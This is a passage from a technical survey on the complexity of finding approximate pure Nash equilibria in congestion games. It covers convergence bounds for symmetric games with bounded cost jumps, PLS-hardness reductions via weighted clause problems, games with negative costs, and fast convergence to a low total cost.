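Congestion games can reach an ε-local optimum without the rounding. *Graph Pricing with Limited Supply* (2019) describes a simpler standard trick of accepting a move only if it improves the total by a set factor. In a congestion game, a player would switch only if the switch divides Φ by more than 1+ε. In the example with a ratio of 2^50, that can happen at most 395 times. This rule requires a search that finds such a switch whenever one exists, and computing each player's best response is enough. The scaling algorithm needs only a search that returns some improving neighbour, however small the improvement. This matters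 when a solution has exponentially many neighbours and finding the best of them is hard. Orlin and colleagues also give a variant that finds a (δ+ε)-local optimum when the search can find only a δ-local one.

### What a near-local minimum guarantees

An ε-local minimum of Φ, like a state whose potential is nearly minimal, need not be an approximate equilibrium. Suppose player A has a single strategy, which costs 1000. Player B uses a private resource that costs 10 and could switch to another that costs 1. If B switches, Φ falls from 1010 to 1001, a drop of less than 1 per cent. The state is therefore an ε-local minimum for ε = 0.01, but B could cut its cost by a factor of 10.

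The scaling algorithm does not always stop at such a state, since its guarantee describes the worst case. Here N = 6 and q is about 0.83, so B's two costs still differ after rounding and B moves. If A's cost is 13,000, q is about 10.7, so both of B's costs round up to the same number and the algorithm stops with B on the higher-cost resource.

The exact meaning of the guarantee follows from Rosenthal's identity, by which a player's saving equals the fall in Φ. If s' is the state after player i's switch, s is an ε-local minimum exactly when

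C_i(s) − C_i(s') ≤ ε · Φ(s') for every player i and every switch.

By switching, each player can save at most ε times the resulting potential. A (1+ε)-approximate equilibrium would require the saving to be at most ε · C_i(s'), which is usually much smaller because a player's cost in most congestion games is only a small part of the potential. The two conditions coincide if every player's cost equals Φ.

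A player's share of the potential can be small even when nobody has a large cost. Suppose each of 1,000 players has a cost of 10 on one private resource and could switch to another with a cost of 1. The potential Φ is 10,000, and a single switch lowers it to 9,991, a drop of about 0.09 per cent. With ε = 0.01, the rule that accepts only switches dividing Φ by more than 1+ε stops immediately, even though every player could cut its cost by a factor of 10 and the potential is ten times its minimum.

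Dividing ε by the number of players rules out this state and the one where A's cost is 1000, but not the one where it is 13,000, because ε becomes 0.005 and B's switch there divides Φ by only about 1.0007. The player with the highest cost has a cost of at least Φ/n, as in Chakraborty and Khanna's proof, so in an ε-local minimum with ε = η/n that player can save at most a fraction η of its cost. Players with much smaller costs may be able to save a larger fraction. A player who can halve its cost in an ε-local minimum must have a cost below 2ε · Φ(s), but the condition does not limit how many such players there are.

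Lowering ε far enough extends the guarantee to even the smallest cost. If every player's cost after a switch is at least a fraction f of the potential, an ε-local minimum is a (1 + ε/f)-approximate equilibrium. Reaching a factor of 1 + η then requires ε = η · f, and the bound on the number of moves grows in proportion to 1/f. In general, f can be as small as c_min/(n · m · c_max), so the bound again depends on the cost ratio c_max/c_min.

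Refining the search for near-local minima is unlikely to remove this obstacle in all games. If, for some fixed α and some ε that is not too small, every ε-local minimum were an α-approximate equilibrium, the scaling algorithm would find α-approximate equilibria in polynomial time, but finding them is PLS-hard in general congestion games. In *Short sequences of improvement moves lead to approximate equilibria in constraint satisfaction*, Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin (2014) also note that a local optimum of a potential can be approximated very precisely under mild assumptions, but an equilibrium cannot. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi (2020), in *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, conclude that the method of Orlin and colleagues gives congestion games only an approximate local optimum of the potential.

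A low total cost does not guarantee an approximate equilibrium either. With linear costs, players who make best responses can quickly reach a state whose total cost is within a constant factor of the minimum. The number of moves is almost linear in n, under mild conditions on how often each player moves. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011) point out in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* that such a state need not be an approximate equilibrium. A few players with small costs have little effect on the total, however badly they have chosen.

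Chien and Sinclair's second objection is that supposedly selfish players would have to know the value of the global potential and limit their own moves accordingly. In the example above, B would have to give up a saving of 90 per cent because A, with whom it shares no resource, has a cost of 1000. B has no reason to follow such a rule, although a central computer could. If players instead make only (1+ε)-moves, they need to know only their own costs.

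Both objections disappear if, whenever any player has a (1+ε)-move, some player with a sizeable share of the potential has one too. Each ordinary (1+ε)-move by such a player then shrinks Φ by a fixed fraction, with no need to round Φ or know its value. Symmetric games have this property if adding one user to a resource cannot raise its cost too sharply.

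## Symmetric games with bounded cost jumps

In a symmetric game, all players can choose from the same strategies. A player with a high cost can therefore copy a lower-cost strategy and do better, unless the switch would greatly raise that strategy's cost. Chien and Sinclair used this observation to prove fast convergence, in a result first published in 2007.

Their theorem limits how sharply costs can rise. A resource has a β-bounded jump if one more user raises its cost by at most a factor β:

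c_r(k+1) ≤ β · c_r(k) for every k ≥ 1.

A linear cost a · k meets this condition with β = 2, because the cost doubles when a second user arrives and grows by smaller factors after that. The cost k³ needs β = 8. Even the exponential cost 2^k meets the condition with β = 2. The condition applies to each resource separately, so one resource may cost 1 and another 2^50.

### The theorem

Suppose that all players have the same strategies, that every resource has a β-bounded jump, and that costs are positive whole numbers that never fall with load. The players make α-moves with α = 1/(1−ε), so each move saves the player more than a fraction ε of its cost. If several players have such a move, the one who can save the largest fraction of its cost goes first. Chien and Sinclair proved that from any starting state, the players reach an α-approximate equilibrium after at most

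n · β · ε⁻¹ · ln(nC)

moves, rounded up, where C is an upper bound on any player's cost.

With 10 players, β = 2, ε = 0.1 and nC = 10,000, the bound is 1,843 moves. The bound depends on the size of the costs only logarithmically. In the earlier example with 10 players, 20 resources and costs between 1 and 2^50, no player's cost exceeds 20 · 2^50. If β = 2, reaching a 1.1-approximate equilibrium (ε = 1/11) then takes at most 8,791 moves, while the bound with c_max/c_min was 2.5 · 10^18.

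A small game shows how symmetry helps. Two players each choose one of three resources, which cost each user 1000k, 10k and k when k players use them. Player A starts on the first and player B on the second, so their costs are 1000 and 10. When only B could use the cheapest resource, its move barely changed Φ. Here A can use it too and would save 99.9 per cent of its cost by moving there, compared with 90 per cent for B, so A moves first and Φ falls from 1010 to 11. B then joins A and cuts its cost from 10 to 2, which leaves Φ at 3 and the players at an exact equilibrium.

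### Why every move lowers the potential substantially

Suppose player i's move changes state s to s'. Let j be any other player, and let s'' be the state that would have resulted if j had switched to i's new strategy instead. The proof first compares i's cost in s' with j's cost in s'', one resource r at a time.

- If i was already using r, it still pays c_r(ℓ_r(s)) there. Player j would pay at most c_r(ℓ_r(s) + 1), which is at most β times as much.
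- If i was not using r, it now pays c_r(ℓ_r(s) + 1), and j would pay no more than that.

Adding these up gives C_j(s'') ≤ β · C_i(s').

Player i had the largest relative gain, so it keeps a smaller or equal fraction of its cost than j would have kept:

C_i(s') / C_i(s) ≤ C_j(s'') / C_j(s) ≤ β · C_i(s') / C_j(s).

This also holds if j's switch would not have been an α-move, because j would then have kept at least a fraction 1−ε of its cost, and i keeps less than that. Cancelling C_i(s') gives C_j(s) ≤ β · C_i(s), so the cost of the player who moves is at least 1/β of the highest cost in the game.

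The rest follows from the potential. As in games with few players, the highest cost is at least Φ(s)/n, so C_i(s) is at least Φ(s)/(βn). The move lowers Φ by more than ε · C_i(s), and so multiplies it by less than

1 − ε/(βn).

After T moves, Φ is below nC · e^(−εT/(βn)). Because costs are positive integers, Φ is always at least 1, and solving for T gives the bound. The argument also works for non-integer costs if we replace nC with the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of Φ.

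By the theorem, the improvement procedure is an FPTAS for symmetric games in which β is at most polynomial in the input size, as long as best responses can be computed in polynomial time. A player's best response gives its largest relative saving, so computing one best response for each of the n players is enough to choose who moves.

### Exact equilibria remain hard to find

In symmetric network games, a min-cost flow gives an exact equilibrium. For symmetric games in general, Chien and Sinclair proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete, even when cost jumps are bounded by β = 2.

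They start from the clause game and add each clause's weight w to the cost of its two resources. These resources then cost w for one or two users and 2w for three or more. To make the game symmetric, they use the extra resources of Fabrikant and colleagues, which now cost D for one user and 2D for two or more, where D is larger than the clause costs of any strategy. The largest value of Φ is at most three times the smallest, so with 10 players and ε = 0.1, at most 220 moves lead to an approximate equilibrium.

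Chien and Sinclair's caveat about padded costs applies to these approximate equilibria. Suppose there are 10 clauses with weights of up to 100, and set D = 2,001. A player in one failed clause of weight 100 pays 2,201 in the padded game and could pay 2,101 by switching. With ε = 0.1 the player stays, because switching saves less than 5 per cent. In the original game, the same switch would cut its cost from 100 to 0.

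### Other orders of moves

Letting the player with the largest relative gain go first requires someone to compare the players' gains. Chien and Sinclair proved the same bound for two other rules. Under one, the player with the highest cost among those who have an α-move goes first. If some player j has a higher cost than the mover i, then j has no α-move, so copying i's new strategy would cost j at least (1−ε) · C_j(s). It would also cost j at most β · C_i(s'), which is less than β(1−ε) · C_i(s). Hence C_j(s) < β · C_i(s), as before.

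Under the other rule, the player with the largest absolute saving moves next. If the highest-cost player has an α-move, the mover saves at least as much as that player could. Otherwise, by the argument for the highest-cost rule, the mover's cost is at least 1/β of the highest cost.

The players do not need a rule at all if everyone gets a regular turn. Let an adversary decide who may move at each step, with the sole restriction that every player gets a turn within any T consecutive steps. A player who has an α-move on its turn makes one, and otherwise nothing happens. The players then reach an approximate equilibrium after at most

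n(β+1) / (ε(1−ε)) · ln(nC) · T

steps, with the part before T rounded up. If the 10 players take turns in a fixed order, T is 10 and the bound in the running example is 30,710 turns, many of which may pass without a move.

The proof follows the player h with the highest cost at the start of an interval of T steps. Other players may lower h's cost before its turn by leaving its resources, but by the lemma used for games with few players, Φ then falls by at least ε times that reduction. If h has an α-move when its turn comes, the total decrease in Φ is at least ε times h's original cost.

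If h has no α-move, copying any other player's strategy would not lower its cost enough, so every other player's cost is at least (1−ε)/β times h's current cost. Unless the players are already at an approximate equilibrium, someone moves during the interval, and that move lowers Φ substantially because no player's cost is small relative to h's. In the worst case, the decrease comes partly from the fall in h's cost and partly from this move, and balancing the two shows that Φ falls by at least a fraction ε(1−ε)/((β+1)n) in every interval.

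Some restriction on the adversary is necessary, because if it could ignore the player with the highest cost forever, the game might never reach an approximate equilibrium.

### Players with different tolerances

One driver might change route to save 0.1 per cent, while another ignores any saving below 10 per cent. Let each player i have its own tolerance ε_i, and let ε_max be the largest. At each step, the player with the largest relative gain still moves. A direct extension of the theorem bounds the number of moves by an expression with the smallest tolerance in the denominator, so one player with a very small tolerance might seem able to keep all the players moving for a long time.

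In fact, fussy players cannot force tolerant ones to move often. For any ε > 0, Chien and Sinclair proved that there are at most

nβ / (ε(1−ε_max)) · ln(nC)

steps, rounded up, at which any player with a tolerance of at least ε has a move available. In the running example, suppose some players have a tolerance of 0.1 and the others 0.001. The tolerant players have a move available at no more than 2,047 steps, although the bound for the whole process is about 205,000. Whenever a player with tolerance ε has a move, the player who actually moves saves at least as large a fraction of its own cost, so Φ falls by a sizeable amount. This result depends on the order of moves and can fail if the player with the highest cost goes first.

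A player with a positive tolerance makes few moves, but it may wait a very long time to make them. Chien and Sinclair constructed a game in which n players with zero tolerance need exponentially many steps to reach an exact equilibrium among themselves. One more player, with a positive tolerance, can leave its starting resource only for a strategy that contains every resource the others use. This strategy is slightly too expensive in every state except the one where the others reach equilibrium, so the tolerant player makes its only move after exponentially many steps.

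### Simultaneous moves and limited information

In all these results, one player moves at a time. Chien and Sinclair left open what happens when everyone moves at once, as when drivers choose their routes each morning. Too many players may then switch to the same low-cost resource. *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) studies a rule for symmetric games that reduces this risk. In each round, every player picks another player at random and calculates how much its own cost would fall if it copied that player's strategy and nobody else moved. If the reduction exceeds a small threshold, the player copies the strategy with a probability proportional to the reduction as a fraction of its current cost.

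The probability is also divided by d, a bound on the elasticity of the costs. A cost with elasticity d, such as a · k^d, rises by about d per cent when the load rises by 1 per cent. Without this division, the expected rise in the cost of a popular resource could be about d times too large.

Under this rule, the players quickly reach a state in which at most a fraction δ of them have costs more than a fraction ε above or below the average. The expected number of rounds is polynomial in d, 1/δ and 1/ε, and logarithmic in the ratio between the largest and smallest potential. This is weaker than an approximate equilibrium because a few players may still have much to gain, and players who only copy one another cannot discover a strategy that nobody uses. If all three drivers start on road b, they stay there because nobody is on road a to be copied. The paper also discusses occasional random exploration,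 which leads the players to an equilibrium in the long run.

The imitation rule assumes that a player can learn what another's strategy would cost. In *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026) assume that players see only the costs and loads of the resources they use themselves. Each player repeatedly adjusts its probability of using each resource, and the rule pulls these probabilities towards the average of all players, which each player estimates from the loads it sees. If everyone follows the rule and costs rise strictly with load, the most that any player could expect to save by switching falls in proportion to t^(−1/3) after t rounds. The limit is a mixed equilibrium in which all players use the same probabilities, and the error is additive, so the result does not give a fast way to reach an approximate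 pure equilibrium.

### Why the jump condition is needed

The extra resources that make any game symmetric also work for approximate equilibria if the cost of sharing one is high enough. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (Magniez, de Rougemont and colleagues, 2011) sets the cost of each of these private resources to zero for one user and D/(1−ε) for two or more, where D is the sum of c_r(n) over all the original resources.

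If two players choose from the same original set, some other set has no player. Either of the two could switch to a strategy from that set, which would reduce that player's cost from more than D/(1−ε) to at most D. This switch is an α-move, so the state is not an α-approximate equilibrium. Every α-approximate equilibrium therefore has exactly one player in each set, and renaming the players to match their sets gives an α-approximate equilibrium of the original game. A fast algorithm for all symmetric games would yield one for all congestion games, which is unlikely because finding α-approximate equilibria of general congestion games is PLS-hard.

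Private resources undermine Chien and Sinclair's proof because they make copying another player's strategy very costly. Suppose player A has a cost of 13,000 and player B could cut its cost from 10 to 1, and give each a private resource that costs 1 for one user and 1,000,000 for two. A may now choose B's lower-cost strategy, but its own cost would then exceed a million. B moves while A stays, and Φ barely changes. The theorem still applies with β = 1,000,000, but its bound is proportional to β. In general, the private resources must cost more than everything else in the game, so a bound linear in β grows with the size of the costs and not just with the number of bits needed to write them.

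Chien and Sinclair regard bounded jumps as part of what symmetry should mean, because players with the same strategy set are not really in the same position if one of them can lock the others out of a strategy by using it first.

### A few resources with unbounded jumps

The theorem survives if a small number of resources break the jump condition. With k exceptional resources, whose costs may rise arbitrarily, Chien and Sinclair bound the number of moves by

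(n · β · ε⁻¹ · ln(nC))^(2^k),

where the quantity in brackets is again rounded up. For a fixed k this is polynomial, but it grows very quickly with k. In the running example, 1,843 moves become about 3.4 million with one exceptional resource, 1.2 · 10^13 with two and 1.3 · 10^26 with three.

The case of one exceptional resource explains the form of the bound. A player who does not use the resource cannot always copy a player who does, because joining it might be extremely costly. But any player can copy a move by someone who was not using the resource or who gives it up, at no more than β times the mover's cost. Every such move therefore lowers Φ by the usual share.

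The remaining moves are by players who use the exceptional resource and keep it. While only these players move, they are playing a smaller game in which that resource has the same constant cost for all of them. The original theorem applies to this smaller game, so in the example it can last for at most 1,843 moves before someone makes a move that counts in the full game. At most 1,843 moves can count in the full game, so the bound is squared. With k exceptional resources, the proof nests smaller games up to 2^k levels deep, because players may use any subset of these resources.

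If each strategy contains at most one exceptional resource, the exponent is only about k. This case covers games with a few classes of players, such as cars, buses and trucks, where each class has its own set of strategies and a private resource that keeps the others out. Treating every player as its own class would make the bound exponential. Chien and Sinclair asked whether a better analysis could avoid this, but Caragiannis and colleagues note that some asymmetric games have only exponentially long sequences of α-moves, even when all jumps are bounded.

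### Negative costs

Players can be paid for using some resources. For example, an authority might reward drivers for taking a certain road, and sellers earn money in the markets they enter. Magniez and colleagues treat such payments as negative costs and study whether the theorem still holds. Because costs can now be negative, an α-move is a switch that saves a player more than ε times the absolute value of their cost.

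If all costs are negative, convergence remains fast. In a market sharing game, n sellers each choose a set of markets, and the sellers in a market of value v divide it equally. With k sellers the cost to each is −v/k, which rises towards zero as the market fills up. For negative costs, a β-bounded jump means that one more user leaves each user with at least 1/β of its previous payment, so these games have β = 2. If the game is symmetric, and the player with the largest absolute saving always goes first, the number of moves is at most proportional to

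(βn² + nm) · ε⁻¹ · ln(nmD),

where D is the largest payment.

Because Φ is now negative, the proof needs a different measure of progress. Magniez and colleagues add a constant to Φ so that it equals the sum of the payments −c_r(k) over all loads k that resource r has not yet reached, for every r. This new potential is never negative, and each move still lowers it by exactly what the mover gains. However, it also includes resources that nobody uses, so even the player with the largest payment may have only a tiny share of it. For example, an empty market worth a billion dollars adds more than a billion to the potential, even if every seller earns only a few dollars.

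If unused resources account for at least half of the potential, one of them must pay its first user at least 1/(2nm) of the potential, and every player can reach that resource because the game is symmetric. If the resources in use account for at least half, some player must already receive at least 1/(2n²) of the potential, and anyone who copies that player's strategy gets at least 1/β of that payment. In both cases, the player who moves either already has a large payment, so increasing it by a fraction ε is a substantial gain, or can get a large payment by switching. The result also holds when some payments grow with the number of users, as the value of a web page may.

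In games with both positive and negative costs, finding an approximate equilibrium is PLS-hard, even if the game is symmetric, all jumps are bounded and no resource's cost changes sign. The reduction replaces a resource that has a large jump with two that have small jumps and that players always use together. For example, suppose a resource costs 0 for one user and 3 million for two or more. One replacement costs 2 million for one user and 4 million for more, and the other costs −2 million for one user and −1 million for more. The total is still 0 for one user and 3 million for two or more, but each replacement's cost changes by only a factor of 2.

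Magniez and colleagues apply the same idea to every resource and every step in its cost, for any constant β above 1. Each resource in an n-player game becomes 2n−1 resources, one with the constant cost c_r(1) and a pair for each further user. Every player's cost in every state stays the same, so the approximate equilibria are unchanged. The private resources that make any game symmetric now satisfy the jump condition. Chien and Sinclair's proof fails because large positive and negative costs can cancel, so limiting the change in each resource's cost to a factor of β no longer limits the change in their sum.

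The problem remains PLS-hard even if a resource's cost can change sign but not magnitude. Combining a resource of constant cost 1.5 million with one whose cost changes from −1.5 million to 1.5 million when a second user arrives produces the same jump of 3 million.

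## Hardness of approximate equilibria in general games

Chien and Sinclair's theorem covers symmetric games with bounded cost jumps. For general congestion games, Alexander Skopalik and Berthold Vöcking proved in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008) that finding an α-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable α > 1, however large.

The problem remains hard even if the approximation factor α grows with the size of the game. For example, if α = 2^n, where n is the number of players, a driver in a 50-player game could stay on a route about a quadrillion times slower than the best alternative. Finding an α-approximate equilibrium would in general still be as hard as finding an exact one.

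The original proof builds a game that simulates a computer. It starts from FLIP, the problem of finding an input to a Boolean circuit such that changing any single bit does not improve the output. Each logic gate becomes a player, and costs shrink from the inputs towards the outputs, so that each gate player responds to the gates before it. The circuit's output should then determine which bit the input players change, but their costs are so much larger than the output players' that they ignore it. Skopalik and Vöcking (2007) sketch their solution in *Inapproximability of Congestion Games*. A group of "clock" players with large costs counts down and triggers changes in the input bits, and a controller player keeps the clock from falling below the value of the current input. The clock can stop only when no single bit change would lower that value.

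### A short proof

Scheder and Tantow (2025) gave a much simpler proof in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems* by adapting the clause game of Fabrikant and colleagues. A clause is now a list of literals (variables or their negations), and it fails if all of them are false. The task is again to find an assignment that no single flip improves.

Each variable is a player and each clause is a resource. A player uses the clauses in which its literal is false, which are those containing the variable's negation if it is set to true and those containing the variable itself if it is set to false. A clause with k literals therefore has k users when it is unsatisfied and fewer when it is satisfied. Its cost is its weight for k users and zero for fewer. As in the earlier clause game, Φ is the total weight of the unsatisfied clauses.

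With ordinary weights, this game shows only that exact equilibria are hard to find. The table lists four clauses in two variables, x and y, first with ordinary weights and then with the costs Scheder and Tantow would use for α = 2.

| Clause | Ordinary weight | Cost for α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| not y | 8 | 27 |
| x | 2 | 9 |
| not x | 2 | 3 |
| x or y | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both variables are false, so that the second and fourth clauses fail. Under the ordinary weights, player x could reduce its cost from 3 to 2 by switching to true. That is a factor of only 1.5, so the state is a 2-approximate equilibrium even though it is not a local optimum of the clause problem. Under the costs in the last column, the same switch reduces x's cost from 10 to 3, which is an α-move.

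The costs in the last column are powers of 3, one for each clause. Scheder and Tantow number the clauses from 0 to m − 1 and first give clause j the weight 2^j. Each weight is larger than all the lighter weights combined, so whether a flip is an improvement depends only on the heaviest clause it repairs or breaks. They prove that finding a local optimum remains PLS-complete with these weights when clauses may have four literals. Because only the order of the clauses matters, any base above 2 leaves the improving flips unchanged. They choose the base 1 + α, so clause j costs (1+α)^j when it fails.

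Suppose now that flipping a variable improves the assignment, and let j be the heaviest clause whose status changes.

1. Clause j fails before the flip and holds afterwards, since otherwise the flip would not be an improvement. The player uses it before the flip, so its cost is at least (1+α)^j.
2. After the flip, the player pays nothing for clauses heavier than j. If one of them failed and contained the variable, it would have held before the flip, so its status would have changed.
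3. The player therefore pays at most for all the clauses lighter than j, which together cost 1 + (1+α) + ... + (1+α)^(j−1) = ((1+α)^j − 1)/α.

The flip cuts the player's cost by a factor of more than α, so it is an α-move. For α = 2 and j = 3, the cost falls from at least 27 to at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. An α-approximate equilibrium has no α-moves, so it has no improving flips and is a local optimum of the clause problem, which completes the reduction.

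In this game, every improving switch is an α-move, so the α-approximate equilibria are the same as the exact equilibria.

The costs are enormous but short to write down. With 100 clauses and α = 2, the largest is 3^99, which has 48 digits. The construction also works without zero costs. If every zero becomes 1 and every other cost is multiplied by αm + 1, each improving flip is still an α-move. For α = 2 and the four clauses above, the bounds of 27 and 13 become 243 and 121, and their ratio is still above 2.

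The reduction also gives each player only two strategies and lets at most four players use any resource. Skopalik and Vöcking's construction allows at most three players on a resource, but the number of strategies per player grows with the input. Two strategies is the fewest a player can usefully have, because a player with only one can be removed by adjusting the resource costs.

The scaling algorithm of Orlin and colleagues also runs in polynomial time on these games, but its rounding removes the cost differences on which the proof depends. Suppose there are 50 variables and 100 clauses, α = 2, and the two heaviest clauses contradict each other, so Φ is always at least 3^98. With ε = 0.01, the algorithm's final rounding unit is about a millionth of Φ, and clauses 0 to 85 all round up to the same cost. Suppose a player's only failed clause is clause 80, and the player could repair it by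 breaking clauses 79 and 78. This move would cut the player's cost by a factor of 2.25, but the algorithm rejects it because, after rounding, two of these clauses cost twice as much as one.

### Why ordered clauses are hard

The short proof relies on the hardness of the clause problem with weights 2^j, and most of the work is in proving that hardness. The problem is easy when clauses have at most two literals. An algorithm can find the best assignment by going through the clauses from heaviest to lightest and keeping each one that can be satisfied together with those already kept. Each check is fast because the clauses are so short. Scheder and Tantow leave the case of three literals open.

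For four literals, they start from FLIP and build on a construction by Mark Krentel from 1989. They first extend the circuit so that it also computes the best neighbour of its input, meaning the best input that differs from it in one bit. The clause problem then has variables for two copies of this circuit, and one more variable, f, that determines which copy is active. From heaviest to lightest, the main groups of clauses require that

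1. the gates of the active copy compute correctly;
2. the output of the active copy is as large as possible;
3. the input of the inactive copy is the best neighbour computed by the active copy;
4. the gates of both copies compute correctly.

Improving flips load the better input into the inactive copy and update its gates one by one. If that copy's output is larger, flipping f makes it the active copy, and the process repeats with the roles reversed. The process can stop only at an input that no single bit change improves. The clauses need four literals because each condition on a gate involves f, the gate's output and its two inputs.

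In Krentel's version, two clauses in the second group have equal weight for each output bit, one for each copy. Ordered weights do not allow ties, and making either clause heavier could block a useful flip of f. Scheder and Tantow therefore add a shared register that records the active copy's output. Switching copies would now require changing f and a register bit at the same time, so they add shadow variables that allow a temporary mismatch. The switch then takes three improving flips, first of a shadow variable, then of the register bit, and finally of f.

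### Polynomial and linear costs

The same proof works if smooth functions replace the clause costs that jump from zero to (1+α)^j. Scheder and Tantow add dummy players with a single strategy so that every failed clause has exactly four users. They choose one increasing function g for the whole game and let clause j cost g(mx + j) when x players use it.

The proof needs g to grow by a factor of at least 1 + α whenever its argument rises by 1. A player in a failed clause j pays at least g(4m + j) for it. After an improving flip, the player may still pay for lighter clauses that fail and for any clauses that hold. The lighter ones have arguments below 4m + j, and clauses that hold have at most three users, so their arguments are at most 3m + (m − 1) = 4m − 1. All these arguments are different, so the player's new cost is less than

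g(4m + j) · [1/(1+α) + 1/(1+α)² + ...] = g(4m + j)/α,

and the flip is again an α-move.

The exponential function g(x) = (1+α)^x meets the growth condition. The power function g(x) = x^d also meets it if d is at least 5m · ln(1+α), because the largest argument is 5m − 1 and (1 + 1/x)^d is then at least 1 + α. The cost (mx + j)^d is a polynomial in the load x with nonnegative coefficients. With m = 100 clauses and α = 2, this bound requires a degree of at least 550. Reducing α to 1.01 lowers the required degree only to 350, since 1 + α is still above 2.

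The proof does not work for polynomials of constant degree d because their costs cannot rise steeply enough. If the coefficients are nonnegative, a resource with three users costs at least (3/4)^d times as much as it does with four. With linear costs, a satisfied clause could therefore cost its users three quarters of what it would cost if unsatisfied, and the saving from satisfying one more clause could be small relative to the total cost of the clauses already satisfied.

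Linear functions do suffice if they can have negative constant terms. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that finding an α-approximate equilibrium is then PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable α > 1, even though no player has a negative cost. They rework Skopalik and Vöcking's simulated computer so that at most two players can use any resource. A linear function can then match any pair of costs for one and two users. For example, a resource that costs 1 for one user and 1,000 for two has the cost 999k − 998 for k users. Without a negative constant, a linear cost could at most double when a second user arrives. Their construction also gives polynomials with nonnegative coefficients, but the degree again grows with the game, here with the number of players.

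### Exponentially long sequences of moves

PLS-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if some PLS problem cannot be solved in polynomial time. Lower bounds on the length of move sequences need no such assumption, but they apply only when players search for an equilibrium through their own moves. A central algorithm may still be fast, as in symmetric network games.

In the clause game, moves correspond one for one to improving flips, so long searches in the clause problem become long sequences of α-moves. Skopalik and Vöcking's reduction also preserves the paths of the search. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* therefore also shows that finding an α-approximate equilibrium that α-moves can reach from a given state is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

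Both games have very steep costs, but Skopalik and Vöcking showed that sequences in asymmetric games can be long even when jumps are bounded. For suitable constants α and β above 1 and every n, they constructed a game with n players, a number of resources proportional to n, and β-bounded jumps. From one of its states, every sequence of α-moves to an α-approximate equilibrium has length exponential in n. Chien and Sinclair's result therefore does not extend beyond symmetric games, regardless of the rule for choosing who moves next.

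Chakraborty and Khanna proved a related result for much larger factors. Their game, whose size is proportional to n, has an exponentially long sequence of best responses that are all α-moves, without reaching an α-approximate equilibrium. This holds for every α up to β^h, where h may be any function that grows more slowly than n/log n, so α can be any constant or any fixed power of n. The result also holds in network games. It is weaker than Skopalik and Vöcking's result in one respect, because it shows that some sequence is long, while theirs covers every sequence from the starting state.

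The factor could not be much larger. If each player makes one best response in turn and costs never fall with load, the players reach a β^(2n)-approximate equilibrium after at most n moves. When a player moves, its cost is at most β^(n−1) times what any alternative would cost if nobody else used it. Players who join its resources later can multiply its cost by at most another β^(n−1). This guarantee has no practical value, because β^(2n) is about 10^12 with β = 2 and 20 players.

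### Fast convergence to a low total cost

Players with tiny costs make almost all the moves in an exponentially long sequence of α-moves, so the total cost might settle long before the players stop moving.

In *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues proved that in asymmetric games with bounded jumps, a polynomial number of α-moves brings the total cost arbitrarily close to the price of anarchy times the lowest total cost of any state. The price of anarchy is the largest possible ratio between the total cost of an exact equilibrium and that lowest cost. It is 2.5 for linear costs and d^(d(1−o(1))) for polynomials of degree d with nonnegative coefficients.

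The proof uses the amount each player could save by a best response if nobody else moved. For linear costs, the total cost of any state is at most 2.5 times the minimum plus twice the sum of these possible savings. In an exact equilibrium the savings are zero, so the total cost is at most 2.5 times the minimum.

Suppose an α-move must save more than a fraction ε of the player's cost, and let the player with the largest absolute saving move first. Players without an α-move can together save at most ε times the total cost. If the others can together save more than δ times the total cost, one of them can save at least a fraction δ/n of it. Φ never exceeds the total cost, so this player's move shrinks Φ by at least a fraction δ/n. That can happen at most

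(n/δ) · ln(Φ_start/Φ_min)

times, where Φ_start is the starting potential and Φ_min the lowest. After that, if not before, the players reach a state where the possible savings are at most (ε+δ) times the total cost. The total cost is then at most 2.5/(1 − 2(ε+δ)) times the minimum.

With 10 players, ε = δ = 0.05 and a starting potential of 20 · 2^50 times the minimum, the players need at most about 7,500 moves to reach a total cost no more than 3.125 times the lowest possible.

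The players do not need to compare their savings if everyone gets a turn within any T consecutive steps. Let j be the player with an α-move that could save the most at the start of such an interval. By j's turn, either the other players have made only moves with small costs, so j can still save at least half as much, or their moves have already lowered Φ substantially. Awerbuch and colleagues require δ to be at least 4ε in this case and show that each interval shrinks Φ by at least a fraction εδ/(4βn). With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.04, β = 2 and T = 10, the bound for the same example is about 75 million turns, far weaker but still polynomial.

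This result requires players to ignore small savings. Awerbuch and colleagues constructed a game with linear costs in which players who make exact best responses still have a high total cost after exponentially many steps. A group of players acts as a binary counter that counts down from 2^n − 1. Each counter player could switch to a resource that would have a low cost if it were empty, but whenever one gets a turn, about √n other players have just moved onto that resource, so the counter player stays where it is. The total cost remains above the minimum by a factor of order √n/log n, although everyone gets regular turns. Caragiannis and colleagues cite this construction as evidence that best responses reach a low total cost quickly only under conditions on how often each player moves.

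The total cost can rise again after it has come close to the benchmark, because an α-move always lowers Φ but not necessarily the total cost. The same polynomial bound limits the number of steps at which the total cost is above the target. With linear costs, the total cost is at most 2Φ, and Φ only falls, so the total cost can never afterwards exceed twice its value at the first good state. For polynomials of degree d, the corresponding factor grows linearly with d.

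### Games whose hardness remains open

The hardness proofs for approximate equilibria do not cover polynomial costs of constant degree with nonnegative coefficients, which include linear travel times and most other standard examples. Exact equilibria, pure or mixed, remain hard to find even when these costs are linear. For mixed equilibria, proofs of completeness for CLS, the class of problems in both PLS and PPAD, covered only congestion games whose strategies need not be paths in a network until *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* appeared in September 2026.

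Scheder and Tantow wrote in October 2025 that no lower bounds were known for approximate pure equilibria in games whose cost functions are polynomials of constant degree. No FPTAS is known for all such games, but none has been ruled out. Caragiannis and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves a factor of 2 + ε for linear costs and a larger constant for higher degrees. Unless every PLS problem can be solved in polynomial time, a hardness result could therefore apply only to smaller factors.

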